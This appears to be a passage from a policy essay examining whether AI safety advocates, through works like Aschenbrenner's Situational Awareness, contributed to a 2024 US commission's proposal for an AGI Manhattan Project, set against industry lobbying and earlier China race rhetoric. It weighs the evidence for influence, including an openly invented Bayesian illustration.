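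Aschenbrenner does not claim to speak for safety advocates. In *V. Parting Thoughts*, he credits "doomers" with foresight but calls their thinking "ossified" and their proposals unworkable. He rejects an indefinite pause, and he is equally scornful of people who want to accelerate AI and deny its dangers. His alternative, "AGI realism", has three principles: superintelligence is a matter of national security, America must lead, and developers must not lose control. Many safety advocates would accept only the third without qualification.

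People who hold the AI safety movement responsible tend to point to the origins of Aschenbrenner's premises. The intelligence explosion, the decisive advantage and the unsolved problem of control were all familiar in safety writing long before 2024. People who deny responsibility point to his conclusion, which most safety advocates opposed. Both observations are correct. Aschenbrenner took his account of AI's power largely from safety circles and added views on China and American leadership that did not depend on them. If his essay influenced the commission, safety advocates supplied some of its premises but did not make the argument themselves. Critics have also argued at length that the essay is an example of securitization, which is a separate charge.

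### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, reached some of the same conclusions. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) is mostly about the good that powerful AI could do in medicine, mental health, poor countries and working life. In a section on peace and government, he proposes an "entente strategy", a term he took from a forthcoming RAND paper, to help democracies keep their advantage. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, advance quickly, and deny or delay its adversaries' access to advanced chips and the machines that make them.

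The coalition would then use its advantage to seek military superiority and to offer the benefits of AI to a growing group of countries that agreed to support its efforts to promote democracy. Amodei hoped that even the most hostile states would eventually find it better to accept the offer than to compete. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* points out that people who argue for racing seldom use the phrase "decisive strategic advantage", although Amodei's "robust military superiority" and Aschenbrenner's "decisive" military advantage express much the same ambition. Both men also hope to trade peaceful benefits for cooperation, with the nuclear diplomacy of the 1950s as a precedent.

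Aschenbrenner and Amodei differ over who should build the technology. Aschenbrenner wants the government in command, with the companies merged or under contract. Amodei wants the government to use alliances and trade restrictions, but he does not ask it to fund, direct or take over AGI development. A state could carry out his whole programme without a Manhattan Project, while companies like Anthropic went on competing for customers. That arrangement also suits his interests as Anthropic's chief executive, so there is reason for caution in treating it as a neutral judgement on how best to make AI safe.

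Amodei returned to the subject in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), after the Chinese company DeepSeek released models that performed nearly as well as American ones at a surprisingly low reported cost. He disputed many commentators' conclusion that export controls had failed, arguing that the cost of training a model of any given quality falls steeply every year and that DeepSeek's results were roughly in line with that trend. Companies spend the savings on training better models, he argued, so their demand for chips still grows. He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and might arrive in 2026 or 2027.

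He argued that if China obtained millions of chips, both countries would have such systems, and he feared that China could devote more of its talent and money to their military uses. If it did not, he thought the United States and its allies might be alone in having them, at least for a time, and might make that lead last because AI systems can help build better ones. He said the aim was to prevent military dominance by authoritarian states, and that people in China should still enjoy the scientific and medical benefits.

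This is race policy in an important sense, since its stated purpose is to reach very powerful AI first and keep a rival from following. But it relies on export controls, which Washington had been using against China since 2022. Amodei did not call for a state crash programme in either essay, and in 2026 he called for the whole industry to slow down. An official who had read only Amodei would have found stronger reasons to restrict chip sales, but no particular reason to propose a government AGI project.

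Amodei's essays also appeared too late to have shaped the commission's research. *Machines of Loving Grace* came out on 11 October 2024, the cutoff date for information in the commission's report, and his essay on DeepSeek came out two months after the proposal. The commissioners could still have read the first essay before they sent the report to Congress in November, and they could have heard similar views from Amodei or his colleagues earlier.

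### How the argument travelled

*Situational Awareness* had more time to reach the commission, because it came out a little over four months before the cut-off. Journalists noticed it quickly. By mid-June the Observer, a British newspaper, had run a column about it, with a call in the headline for the United States to "make AI its next Manhattan Project". In the subheading, the newspaper described the essay as turning from a warning to humanity into "a rallying cry" for American military industry.

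The Observer's headline removed the distinction Aschenbrenner had tried to make. He had written that officials would one day ask whether they needed a Manhattan Project, but the headline presented it as something the country must do. Anyone who read only the headline would have learned of the comparison and the demand, but not of his requests on lab security or alignment. People who know a long text only from such coverage may still be influenced by it, but they would be unlikely to cite it.

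American coverage was more restrained. On 23 June Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) summarized the series in ten points for its readers, many of whom work in politics. It warned that the author relied on "lots of speculation and projection", but recommended the series as a guide to what influential people in Silicon Valley were telling one another. About a week after the series appeared, *The AI guys meet national security* gave the reaction of a reader who was disturbed by what the series showed about how part of the AI industry sees its place in the world. In August, Kannegieter's rebuttal brought the argument to a publication for lawyers and officials who work on security.

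The essay's most famous reader was Ivanka Trump, whose father, Donald Trump, was then running for president. On 25 September, 16 days before the commission's cut-off, she recommended it to her followers on X as an "excellent and important read". She held no office at the time, and her post shows only that the essay had reached people close to a candidate. Michael Kuiken, who says he proposed the AGI programme, was a Democratic appointee, so a recommendation from the Trump family seems unlikely to have influenced him. His fellow commissioner Jacob Helberg had donated to Trump's campaign and is more likely to have read the post, but he already wanted technological dominance in February.

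Claims about the essay's influence tend to go further than this evidence allows. An anonymous post, *Antidote to situational awareness*, asserts that the essay "deeply influenced the national security apparatus" and the Trump administration, and cites as support that Ivanka Trump shared it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how a government programme might keep its secrets, links to the commission's report, Ivanka Trump's post and the essay in neighbouring footnotes. The footnotes show that writers in 2025 associated the three documents, but they do not show that the commission had done so in 2024, although a reader who follows the links could easily infer a single chain of events.

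A statement by an official who had read the essay would be much better evidence, and it would be reasonable to expect one. In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance said in an interview that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which a race with China leads to disaster. No comparable statement connects *Situational Awareness* to the commission. Kuiken did not mention the essay when he explained his proposal to Axios. Dean Ball, who joined the White House science office in 2025, had cited it in his newsletter in November 2024, but he did so while criticising the commission's idea.

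Even a statement like Vance's would prove only that an official had read an essay. He might have rejected its argument, or used it to defend a policy he already favoured. Showing influence would require either a statement from him that the essay changed his mind or a record of his views before and after he read it. Kuiken's private papers or the commission's drafts and correspondence might contain such a record.

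### How much resemblance and timing can show

Without such a record, the case for influence rests on similarities between the recommendation and the essay, some of which are suggestive. Both compare an AGI programme to the Manhattan Project and envisage carrying it out through contracts with private companies. Kuiken warned of a "perpetual" disadvantage if China got AGI first, and Aschenbrenner had written that a country a few months behind might be left behind permanently. Kuiken also told his colleagues to plan as if China could be further ahead than it looked, which is close to Aschenbrenner's advice to assume an all-out Chinese effort.

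Each similarity also has an ordinary explanation. Levin and Maas had compared a possible AGI programme to the Manhattan Project four years earlier, and any American describing a huge government research effort may think of the same example. The Pentagon buys nearly everything through contracts, and someone with Kuiken's background did not need to read an essay to plan for the worst.

Aschenbrenner's most urgent request was for protection against Chinese spies, but the recommendation contains nothing about the security of AI companies. It also omits the chain of command, the alliance of democracies and the alignment research he proposed. A commissioner who had read the essay closely would probably have kept the part about espionage, since it would have appealed to a commission on China. Helberg's statement that China was racing towards AGI cannot have come from Aschenbrenner, who thought Beijing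 had not yet recognised the importance of AGI. If the essay influenced the proposal, it more likely did so through conversation or headlines than through close reading.

A calculation with invented numbers can show how strongly similar vocabulary supports a claim of influence. Suppose someone starts with even odds that *Situational Awareness* influenced the commission's recommendation. Suppose also that the commission would have used vocabulary like Aschenbrenner's with a probability of 0.6 if he had influenced it and 0.3 if he had not. Bayes' rule, a formula for updating beliefs, multiplies the starting odds by the ratio of these two probabilities, which is 2. The odds therefore rise from 1:1 to 2:1, a probability of 67 percent.

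The recommendation does not cite the essay. Commissioners often don't cite what influenced them, so the probability of no citation might be 0.7 if the essay did influence them. If it didn't, the probability is perhaps 0.95, since someone might still have cited the essay for support. Multiplying the odds of 2 by 0.7 and dividing by 0.95 gives about 1.47, or a probability of roughly 60 percent. The missing citation therefore lowers the probability of influence by only seven percentage points, leaving it not far above the initial 50 percent.

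Small changes to the inputs affect the result more than anything in the evidence. If AGI vocabulary had become so common by the autumn of 2024 that the probability of seeing it was 0.5 with influence and 0.4 without, the result would be 48 percent. On the original numbers, a person who began by thinking influence 20 percent likely would end at 27 percent, and one who began at 80 percent would end at 85, so the evidence would leave them almost as far apart as before. If the absence of a request for lab security had a probability of 0.5 with influence and 0.9 without, the result would fall from 60 percent to 45, reversing the modest gain.

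The timing is very weak evidence that the essay influenced the recommendation. The essay came first, but that only rules out influence in the other direction. Aschenbrenner was also responding to new models and investments that could have led a commissioner to think about AGI without him, so the two could have arrived at similar proposals independently, a few months apart.

Testimony from a commissioner would be much stronger evidence. Suppose that if the essay had persuaded him, there was a one in five chance he would say so publicly, and that if it had not, there was a one in 200 chance he would say it had. His statement would then multiply the odds by 40 and raise the illustrative 60 percent to about 98.

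## The case that safety advocates fed race policy

No commissioner appears to have given such testimony. People who hold safety advocates responsible therefore rely on a longer chain of events, in which *Situational Awareness* is at most one link. On their account, advocates spent years arguing that AGI was near and would give overwhelming power to whoever controlled it. Some noticed that officials cared more about national security than about human extinction, and began to present AI as a security matter. Officials who already saw China as the main rival believed the claim about power but dropped the warning that came with it. A crash programme followed, since no government wants its enemy to get a decisive weapon first. These critics accept that the advocates did not want a race, but say they should have known how a government would interpret their arguments.

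There is direct evidence for the early links. Advocates published their forecasts, and some presented AI as a security matter. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, a leading safety advocate, published a strategy paper on superintelligence with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI had recently won a defence contract. Leicht, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, called it the second seminal essay in two years to make sweeping claims about the military implications of advanced AI. The strategy paper appeared too late to influence the commission, but it shows that Aschenbrenner was not alone in framing AI as a security matter.

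There is less evidence about the officials. The commission's recommendations never mention the safety or alignment of AI, which is consistent with the commissioners having heard the warning and discarded it, or never having heard it. Michael Kuiken had heard it by February 2025 and still defended the programme. His talk of a "perpetual" disadvantage suggests that he himself inferred the need for a crash programme from AGI's power, but he has not said where he got his belief in that power.

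### How an issue becomes a matter of security

Securitization theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in a 1998 book, describes how a claim about danger can change what a government is prepared to do. A speaker with some authority declares that a "referent object", usually the state, faces a threat to its survival, and asks for extraordinary measures that the normal rules of politics would not allow. The attempt succeeds only if the audience whose consent matters accepts it. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, a journal article that applies the theory, points out that success shows the speaker was persuasive but does not show that the state was in danger.

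Futerman (2024) argues in *Against Aschenbrenner* that the number of deaths something causes is not what makes it a security matter. Suppose country A builds a coal plant near its border and the pollution kills ten people a year in country B. Almost everyone would think it insane for B to bomb the plant. But if A fired a missile that killed five people, B might seriously consider bombing the launch site. The missile counts as a security matter even though it does less harm.

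In these terms, the commission was the speaker in November 2024 and Congress was the audience. The threatened object was America's position in the world, and the extraordinary measure was the DX rating, which would put government orders ahead of other customers'. Aschenbrenner, whom Futerman describes as essentially a 23-year-old with an investment firm, had no authority to ask Congress for such a measure, and at most he helped to persuade people who did.

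The theory is more useful for recognising such a speech than for explaining why it worked. Scholars who had used it in their own research complained on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva that it remained underdeveloped and treated rhetoric apolitically. Explaining why the commission accepted one account of AI and ignored others also requires evidence about the commissioners.

### Futerman's argument against Aschenbrenner

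Gideon Futerman, who later co-wrote *The Manhattan Trap*, published his essay in July 2024, four months before the commission's proposal. He drew on the work of Nathan Sears, a political scientist who asked why great powers so often fail to deal with threats to all of humanity. Sears's 2023 doctoral thesis compared ten cases, including atomic energy, biological weapons, the ozone hole, climate change and AI.

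In each case, some people described the danger as a threat to all of humanity that required states to restrain themselves, while others described it as a threat from a rival that required their nation to become stronger. Scholars call the first view "macrosecuritization" because the threatened object is larger than a state. Sears found that where the national view won, the great powers failed to agree on a response equal to the danger. After the Second World War, for instance, they came to fear losing a nuclear arms race more than they feared the weapons, and plans for international control collapsed.

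Futerman argues that Aschenbrenner wrote from a national point of view. By his count, *Situational Awareness* mentions "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. It uses "existential" seven times, but only once unambiguously about the danger that AGI poses to humanity, and three times about an "existential race" with China. Aschenbrenner worried most that China might steal the weights of an automated AI researcher just before an intelligence explosion. Word counts are a crude measure, since Aschenbrenner also spent a chapter on how developers might lose control of AI. But Futerman is right that the essay presents China as the main enemy.

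Futerman's central charge is that the essay helps create the dangerous world Aschenbrenner claims to describe. Once officials believe that AGI decides whether their country survives, he argues, they stop weighing pros and cons in the ordinary way. A moratorium or a shared international project becomes unthinkable, and safety measures look like distractions. A race can then begin even if no other country is racing. Futerman's example is the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when Americans feared a Soviet lead that did not exist. He also doubts that the United States could use a lead to slow down, as Aschenbrenner hoped, because officials frightened enough of China to start the project would have to become much less frightened to pause it.

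Futerman also argues that if AGI is as expensive as Aschenbrenner expects, perhaps only a government could pay for it, and only if it thought national survival was at stake. In that case talk of a race would make AGI arrive sooner, and without such talk states would give up fairly little by pausing, because they would only be declining to buy something ruinously expensive. This argument looks weaker than it did in 2024. Levin and Maas had thought $80 billion a year was far more than private firms could afford, but in 2025 a participant in a discussion of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, put spending on AI capabilities at $200 billion.

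Stephen Clare, replying to Futerman on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that Futerman had neglected incentives by treating the matter as a choice between narratives. Aschenbrenner had argued that a safety treaty would be unstable because each side would gain so much by breaking it. Clare thought that if this is true, a better narrative will not help. Futerman admitted that he had missed the passage on treaties, but still found its argument too thin. He thought states that mainly want security rather than dominance might well settle into a stable agreement. Clare agreed that Aschenbrenner was far too dismissive of cooperation, but thought Futerman still had to show that security framing was more dangerous on balance than seeking an agreement that might fail. Another commenter, Charlie Harrison, suggested that military and economic incentives could matter at least as much as rhetoric.

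The same objection applies to Sears's cases. Futerman lists the ozone hole among the successes for the humanity account, but no army needed the chemicals that caused it. Great powers may adopt the national account when a technology is useful in war and the humanity account when it isn't. If so, the incentives would explain both the rhetoric and the outcome. Scholars also disagree about what counts as success. Futerman counts nuclear non-proliferation as at least a partial success, while *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (2024) concludes that every attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has failed so far. It also says that researchers have generally neglected failed securitizations, which would tend to make rhetoric look more powerful than it is.

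Another difficulty for Futerman is that Aschenbrenner did not invent the national account of AI, though he may have extended it from AI in general to superintelligence. Futerman himself cites Sears for the point that people had already securitized AI as a technology for national supremacy. Sears died in March 2023, according to the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, and *Situational Awareness* came out more than a year later.

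### Forecasts that help to make themselves true

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit made a similar charge in a comment on *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that maps pull the territory towards them, and warned people to be careful which maps they summon. He thought many of Aschenbrenner's observations were correct, but that the overall picture, including both the predicted dangers and the proposed solutions, pulled the world towards catastrophe. He did not believe Aschenbrenner's likely defence that he was only being realistic.

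A forum member called jacobjacob was blunter about Aschenbrenner's intentions in a comment on Futerman's essay. jacobjacob agreed with many of Aschenbrenner's empirical claims and was making plans based on them, but objected that his essay called a political outcome "inevitable", flattered its readers as members of a small elite, and received what looked like coordinated praise on the day it appeared. To jacobjacob, this suggested an attempt to "meme a narrative into existence via self-fulfilling prophecy". Another member, Joseph Miller, replied that these were mostly factual claims and that there is nothing wrong with making them if they are true. Neither could show what Aschenbrenner had intended, but a prediction can help bring about the outcome it describes even if its author doesn't intend that.

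A forecast that a race to AGI is inevitable could help cause one. An American official who reads this in an essay, and doesn't know what Beijing is planning, might treat it as evidence of Chinese intentions and fund a programme as a precaution. Chinese officials might have ignored the essay, but they would respond to the programme by starting their own, which would give the American official evidence that the forecast was right. Each side would have acted sensibly given what it believed, although both might have preferred that neither had started. One LessWrong commenter compared this to a map that shows a town where there is none. If enough buyers and sellers go there expecting a town, one will soon form.

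This can happen in a trust dilemma, but in a prisoner's dilemma both governments would race even without the essay. The mechanism also works the same way no matter who makes the forecast. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* also complains of a self-fulfilling prophecy, but its example is Sam Altman of OpenAI, who warned about what China would do if it took the lead.

One reader also feared that if security officials first met the idea of superintelligence in Aschenbrenner's essay, they would fix on the contest with China before they came across any other way of thinking about it. The commission's proposal fits this fear, and the day after it appeared, a forum member called Kulveit's comment prescient. But Aschenbrenner had also predicted that officials would start asking for an AGI Manhattan Project. The proposal is therefore equally good evidence for his view that such a project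 was coming anyway and for Kulveit's view that the essay would help bring it about.

### The forum discussion of November 2024

In the thread under Larks's post, a user called sapphire admitted that "we contributed to this". Sapphire had spent the day crying about the news, and wrote that many important people had read Aschenbrenner's essay, which he had promoted hard. But sapphire added that the "background work" was older than his involvement, and that the movement had been "totally careless and self aggrandizing".

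Michael Dickens, another user, thought the recommendations were very bad but did not feel that he had contributed to them. He wrote that he might have done more to prevent them, but that it was not obvious what. The user akash thought the essay had probably been influential, but asked whether the effective altruism movement had made Aschenbrenner write his chapter on competition with China as he did. Akash believed the consensus in the movement was against starting a great power war. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that the movement and its central ideas deserved a good part of the credit for Aschenbrenner's influence and intellectual growth. He doubted that Aschenbrenner would have written the essay without that community and mentors such as Holden Karnofsky.

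akash accepted this, but denied that it made the whole movement responsible. Aschenbrenner's mentors had presumably not hoped for an arms race. Nobody would have built nuclear weapons without the physicists of the 1930s either, and even if those physicists had held to better ethical norms, it is unclear that this would have prevented the bomb. The comparison works against blaming everyone who belonged to a movement or taught in it. It is less help to those who knew what Aschenbrenner was going to argue and promoted it anyway.

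The thread is most useful as evidence of what the movement gave Aschenbrenner. Habryka knew the community well, and admissions against one's own side usually deserve some weight. But nobody in the thread described any contact with the commission, and sapphire didn't name any of the important readers. Admitting guilt also implies having had influence, so people who tend to overestimate their movement's importance may overstate its blame.

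### Which warnings were to blame

People who agree that safety advocates fed the race often disagree about what the advocates should have done differently. Those who blame *Situational Awareness* and a few similar essays think the rest of the movement could have gone on warning about AI as before. At least one reader, a forum member rather than an official, reported that *Situational Awareness* had made national security seem the most promising path, and that Futerman's reply, *Against Aschenbrenner*, had been chastening. Futerman was unsure how seriously anyone outside the safety community took Aschenbrenner, and expected the essay's effect to depend mostly on whether that community supported or opposed it. Many of its members opposed it, but the commission still made its proposal, which suggests either that their criticism never reached Washington or that the idea did not depend on their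 support.

A broader version of the charge blames security framing in general. Almost every warning that AI could kill everyone is a security claim in Buzan's sense, so the complaint has to be about warnings that focus on protecting the nation rather than humanity. Some advocates had anticipated this problem. In 2021 Karnofsky contrasted a "caution" frame, which emphasises the danger of building powerful AI too fast, with a "competition" frame, which emphasises who gets it first, and he worried that people would overrate the competition frame by default. Critics outside the movement think the two frames work together. The AI Now Institute's *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* argues that talk of an arms race and speculation about existential risk both serve to justify a hurried rollout of military AI. That report is about unreliable weapons rather than a crash programme for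 AGI, and it blames safety efforts led mainly by people in industry.

There is little direct evidence that advocates chose security language to gain a hearing. In the LessWrong discussion of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, one commenter wondered whether the US government would take alignment seriously if someone presented it as a race to solve the problem. Critics suspect advocates of this kind of reasoning, but this was one person's suggestion, made after the commission had reported. The choice of language also may not have mattered much. Jacob Helberg already wanted technological dominance in February 2024, and an official like him could, on his own, turn a warning about a danger to humanity into one about China.

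In its broadest form, the argument is that any warning about powerful AI would have led to a race. A commenter in the November thread argued that the movement had always tried to convince people that superintelligent AI was imminent and immensely powerful, so its members could not be shocked when some of those people ignored the danger and decided to build it first. Landau-Taylor (2025) makes the same argument at length in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*. He says the movement has already made this mistake once, with entrepreneurs. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, met its founder at an event held by an institute that the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had started. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference in 2015 and helped to found OpenAI later that year. In 2017 Open Philanthropy directed $30 million to OpenAI, then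 a nonprofit.

Landau-Taylor expects governments to react as the entrepreneurs did. He argues that if advocates convince Washington that AI is the key to humanity's future, it will develop AI for the military, as it has with every important technology for a century, rather than regulate it to a halt. He also says this was foreseeable. In 2013 he asked two leaders of the movement why their campaign would not simply inspire people to build AI faster. Both knew the argument and admitted this could happen, but neither explained why the campaign's benefits would outweigh that risk. This is his own recollection, published more than a decade later, but a commenter on LessWrong confirmed that the worry was old and said that fear of military use was why advocates had mostly stayed away from government until two or three years earlier.

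That confirmation also weakens the charge, because people who avoided officials until about 2022 had little time to persuade them. In the November thread, someone answered the commenter who called the race predictable by saying that AGI probably would be powerful, and that the alternative to telling people so was to lie. Many advocates had kept quiet, and a substantial part of the movement had argued against discussing AI's power in public. The person who replied thought silence had achieved little, because the technology's power becomes obvious as it arrives. One LessWrong user had said nothing in public for years for fear of making things worse, and could claim only not to have helped create OpenAI, which was founded anyway.

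Other replies questioned whether attracting the government's attention was a mistake. One commenter estimated that only $100 million a year goes to AI safety and thought a worried government could multiply that many times over, but could add relatively little to the $200 billion already going into capabilities. The commission's proposal is a poor example of this, since the commission asked for money and priority for AI companies and nothing for safety. Another commenter denied that most policy organisations in the movement were trying to slow AI down, and said they wanted transparency, safety research, the groundwork for international agreements and slower AI development in China. That last aim makes it harder to say that the movement had no part in the rivalry.

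Landau-Taylor's history also suggests that safety advocates could have influenced policy even if no official had read a safety essay. Kuiken may just have been watching the AI companies. If safety advocates helped start and staff those companies, they may have influenced him through what the companies built. But they would then share responsibility with investors, engineers and customers who had never worried about extinction, and with the many researchers working on the same technology for other reasons.

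## The case that the pressure to race came from elsewhere

Some people argue from the timing that safety advocates had little to do with race policy. Americans started to talk about an AI race with China in 2017, but according to one LessWrong commenter, most safety advocates stayed away from government until about 2022. In the meantime, defence officials, military contractors and technology companies promoted the rivalry for their own reasons, and at least one executive reportedly warned officials about an "AGI Manhattan Project". On this view, officials already wanted to beat China at AI, and the success of ChatGPT was enough to make them want to beat China at AGI.

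### Race talk before ChatGPT

*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, traces American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. In a sponsored article in The Atlantic, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS said the United States was "at the precipice of another defining moment in history". They thought the contest would matter at least as much as the space race.

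Technology companies soon began to use the Chinese threat to argue against regulation as well. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified at a Senate hearing on privacy after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users without their consent. He told senators that if they restricted American work in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". The same argument could be made against restricting almost any technology.

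In 2019 Mark Esper, the secretary of defense, urged technology companies to work with the military on AI and warned them about China's ambitions. The AI Now Institute's report that year drew attention to talk of an "AI arms race", and the institute has said that most of the loudest voices come from the technology industry and the defense establishment. The report came out five years before the commission's proposal, so it could not have been an attempt to assign or avoid blame for it.

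Congress had meanwhile set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. It was separate from the body that proposed the AGI programme. In his letter in the commission's *Final Report* (2021), the executive director describes its mission as keeping America's advantage in AI. He writes that nearly everyone it consulted in government, business and universities agreed that AI was enormously powerful and that the country urgently needed to invest more in it. His letter mentions neither China nor AGI, but elsewhere in the report, as quoted by Transformer, the commissioners warned that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". They asked for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's spending on AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI companies, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment.

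Three years before the 2024 proposal, a commission created by Congress was already recommending that the government respond to China by spending heavily on AI and working with private companies. The commission had some connection to safety circles through Jason Matheny, who worked for it and had studied existential risk at Oxford. But its recommendations would have made sense to someone who expected AI to be no more than a very useful military and industrial technology. Michael Kuiken advises the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt founded to continue the commission's work, though Kuiken may have taken on that role after 2024.

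### Contractors, lobbyists and the China argument

Companies that sold AI to the military had the most direct interest in the rivalry. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, and that the country that built new technology into warfare fastest "wins". Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia would. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale won a $249 million defence contract in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Both companies profited while officials worried about China, but this does not show that they caused the worry, and the armed forces would probably have bought some AI from them anyway.

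In a review of the academic and policy literature on the "AI cold war", He and Heeks (2025) attribute the idea less to companies and largely to state actors and policy pundits, who saw AI as vital to national security and to a contest of ideologies. They report that critics think the idea exaggerates China's abilities and serves the interests of technology firms and defence contractors. Both accounts could be true, since a contractor's warning is more persuasive to an official who already believes it, and neither requires safety advocates to have played a part.

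After ChatGPT's release, the argument moved into debates on general AI models. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses the Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings of 2023 and 2024. Industry witnesses often appealed to hostility between nations and linked the free development of AI to protecting American values, and several senators then repeated the link. Kuiken still worked for the Senate's Democratic leader during most of this period, so he could have picked up the idea from industry witnesses or from senators who had heard them.

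Lobbyists also used competition with China to argue against safety legislation. In 2024 California legislators considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test their most powerful models for dangers before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". According to Responsible Statecraft, Marc Andreessen, one of the firm's founders, said that policymakers who favour regulating AI change their minds when he brings up China in private, and conclude that "we need to beat the Chinese". Shakeel Hashim, a journalist who covers AI, told the same publication that experienced lobbyists talk about China a great deal "because it works".

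This is some of the best evidence that race rhetoric did not depend on the safety movement, because the people using it were trying to defeat a bill that many safety advocates supported. Grace Werner, who wrote about the trend in Palladium three months before the commission reported, thought AI companies and investors had shifted over the previous two years from promising benefits for all of humanity to warning about what China would do with the technology. She believed this was almost the only argument that could win support from both parties for government spending. Altman, for example, used it in an opinion article to ask for public-private partnerships to build data centres and power supplies.

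Still, most of these companies did not want what the commission proposed. The campaign against SB 1047 used China as a reason for government to leave AI companies alone, whereas the commission wanted government to finance them and to use the DX rating to put its orders ahead of other customers'. An AI company might welcome the contracts, but a cloud provider that had to turn away customers might not. Lobbying explains why "beat China" was a familiar phrase in Washington by 2024, but it is a weaker explanation for why anyone attached the phrase to a wartime programme.

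The history in Transformer also comes from people with a stake in the dispute. Transformer discloses that its primary funder is Coefficient Giving, which has paid for a good deal of AI safety work and also funds the journalism centre where the article's author works. The article summarises a forthcoming paper that the author wrote with Hashim, who edits Transformer, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher who had warned about race rhetoric in 2018. People this close to the safety movement may prefer a history that blames Silicon Valley. But the author also names Coefficient Giving's grants among the influences on the Biden administration, and someone who wanted to protect the funder would have left that out. Much of the evidence is also testimony, advertisements and contracts that readers can check.

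### Manhattan Projects before the commission's

Sam Altman's warning about China is the earliest of these episodes to link AGI, China and the Manhattan Project. Landymore, in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan*, summarises a New Yorker investigation, which reported that from 2017 Altman repeatedly told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". He said OpenAI would need billions in government funding to keep up. When officials asked how he knew, he answered, "I've heard things." Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, adds that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a programme. One official who looked into the claim concluded that Altman was using it as "a sales pitch".

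The New Yorker also described discussions inside OpenAI that year. Greg Brockman, now the company's president, reportedly suggested that it could raise money by playing governments, including those of China and Russia, against one another. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, called the idea "a prisoner's dilemma", in which every nation would have to pay because it would be dangerous not to. According to Landymore, the company dropped the plan after some employees threatened to quit. In PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*, OpenAI calls this account "ridiculous" and says that nobody took such a plan seriously.

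If the report about Altman is accurate, an AI company was trying to persuade Washington to race to AGI when Aschenbrenner was still a teenager. Altman had an ordinary commercial motive, and the Chinese plan of 2017 had given people a reason to listen. But his company had used the safety movement's language from the start and received its grant from Open Philanthropy in 2017, so Altman may have learned from safety advocates to talk about AGI as something that could change the balance of power. However, one of the employees who resisted Brockman's idea, the policy and ethics adviser Page Hedley, had proposed international cooperation on safety to avoid an arms race. The people at OpenAI who took safety most seriously may therefore have been the ones who objected to promoting a race.

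The pitch also seems to have failed. The officials looked for the Chinese programme, did not find it, and did not start an American one. So the episode shows that someone could think of the analogy without *Situational Awareness*, but not that the analogy persuaded anyone before 2024. Something must have made officials more receptive in the following seven years, and the obvious candidates are better AI models and what safety writers and others said about them.

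Andreessen discussed the same comparison publicly in March 2024, eight months before the commission made its proposal. Fortune (2024) reported his fear that China could steal American AI secrets as Soviet spies had stolen those of the atomic bomb. He thought American AI companies had very poor security, a complaint that Aschenbrenner's essay made at much greater length three months later. Andreessen is among the safety movement's best-known opponents, so it is hard to blame the movement directly for his version. But he may have been taking up a comparison that other people had made, perhaps to show what would follow if they were right about AGI. Fortune's account does not establish where he got the comparison.

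A draft executive order by Donald Trump's allies may be another independent source of the pressure to race. The Washington Post revealed the draft in July 2024, and Business Insider's *Trump's allies are working on a plan to create 'Manhattan Projects'* (2024) summarised the Post's report on the 17th. But *Situational Awareness* had come out six weeks earlier. The allies may have begun writing before they could have seen it, but the publication date alone cannot show that they did.

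The content of the draft is better evidence of independence than its timing. According to Business Insider and DailyAI, the order would have launched a series of "Manhattan Projects" for military AI, rolled back the Biden administration's AI rules, and set up "industry-led" agencies to examine models and protect them from foreign adversaries. A series of projects to develop military technology resembles ordinary defence procurement much more than a single race to AGI. The plan to protect models from adversaries does recall Aschenbrenner's worries about espionage, but Andreessen had those worries too. The draft therefore shows that "Manhattan Project" was a natural name for a big defence programme in the summer of 2024, but it does little to explain why the commission's version was about AGI.

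### Whether China was racing to AGI

Jacob Helberg explained the commission's choice to Reuters by saying that China was racing towards AGI. If that were true, it would be the strongest evidence that the pressure came from elsewhere, since a real Chinese crash programme would have alarmed Washington whatever safety advocates said.

A government can compete hard in AI without racing to AGI. It might subsidise chips, train engineers, buy AI-equipped military drones, and push factories and hospitals to use the technology. A government racing to AGI would probably also take steps such as concentrating scarce chips in a few laboratories, hiding their best results and making AGI a national goal. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND Corporation volume, cites an article that counts five different AI "races" between the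 United States and China. Someone who sees China competing hard in one of them can easily assume that it is competing in all of them.

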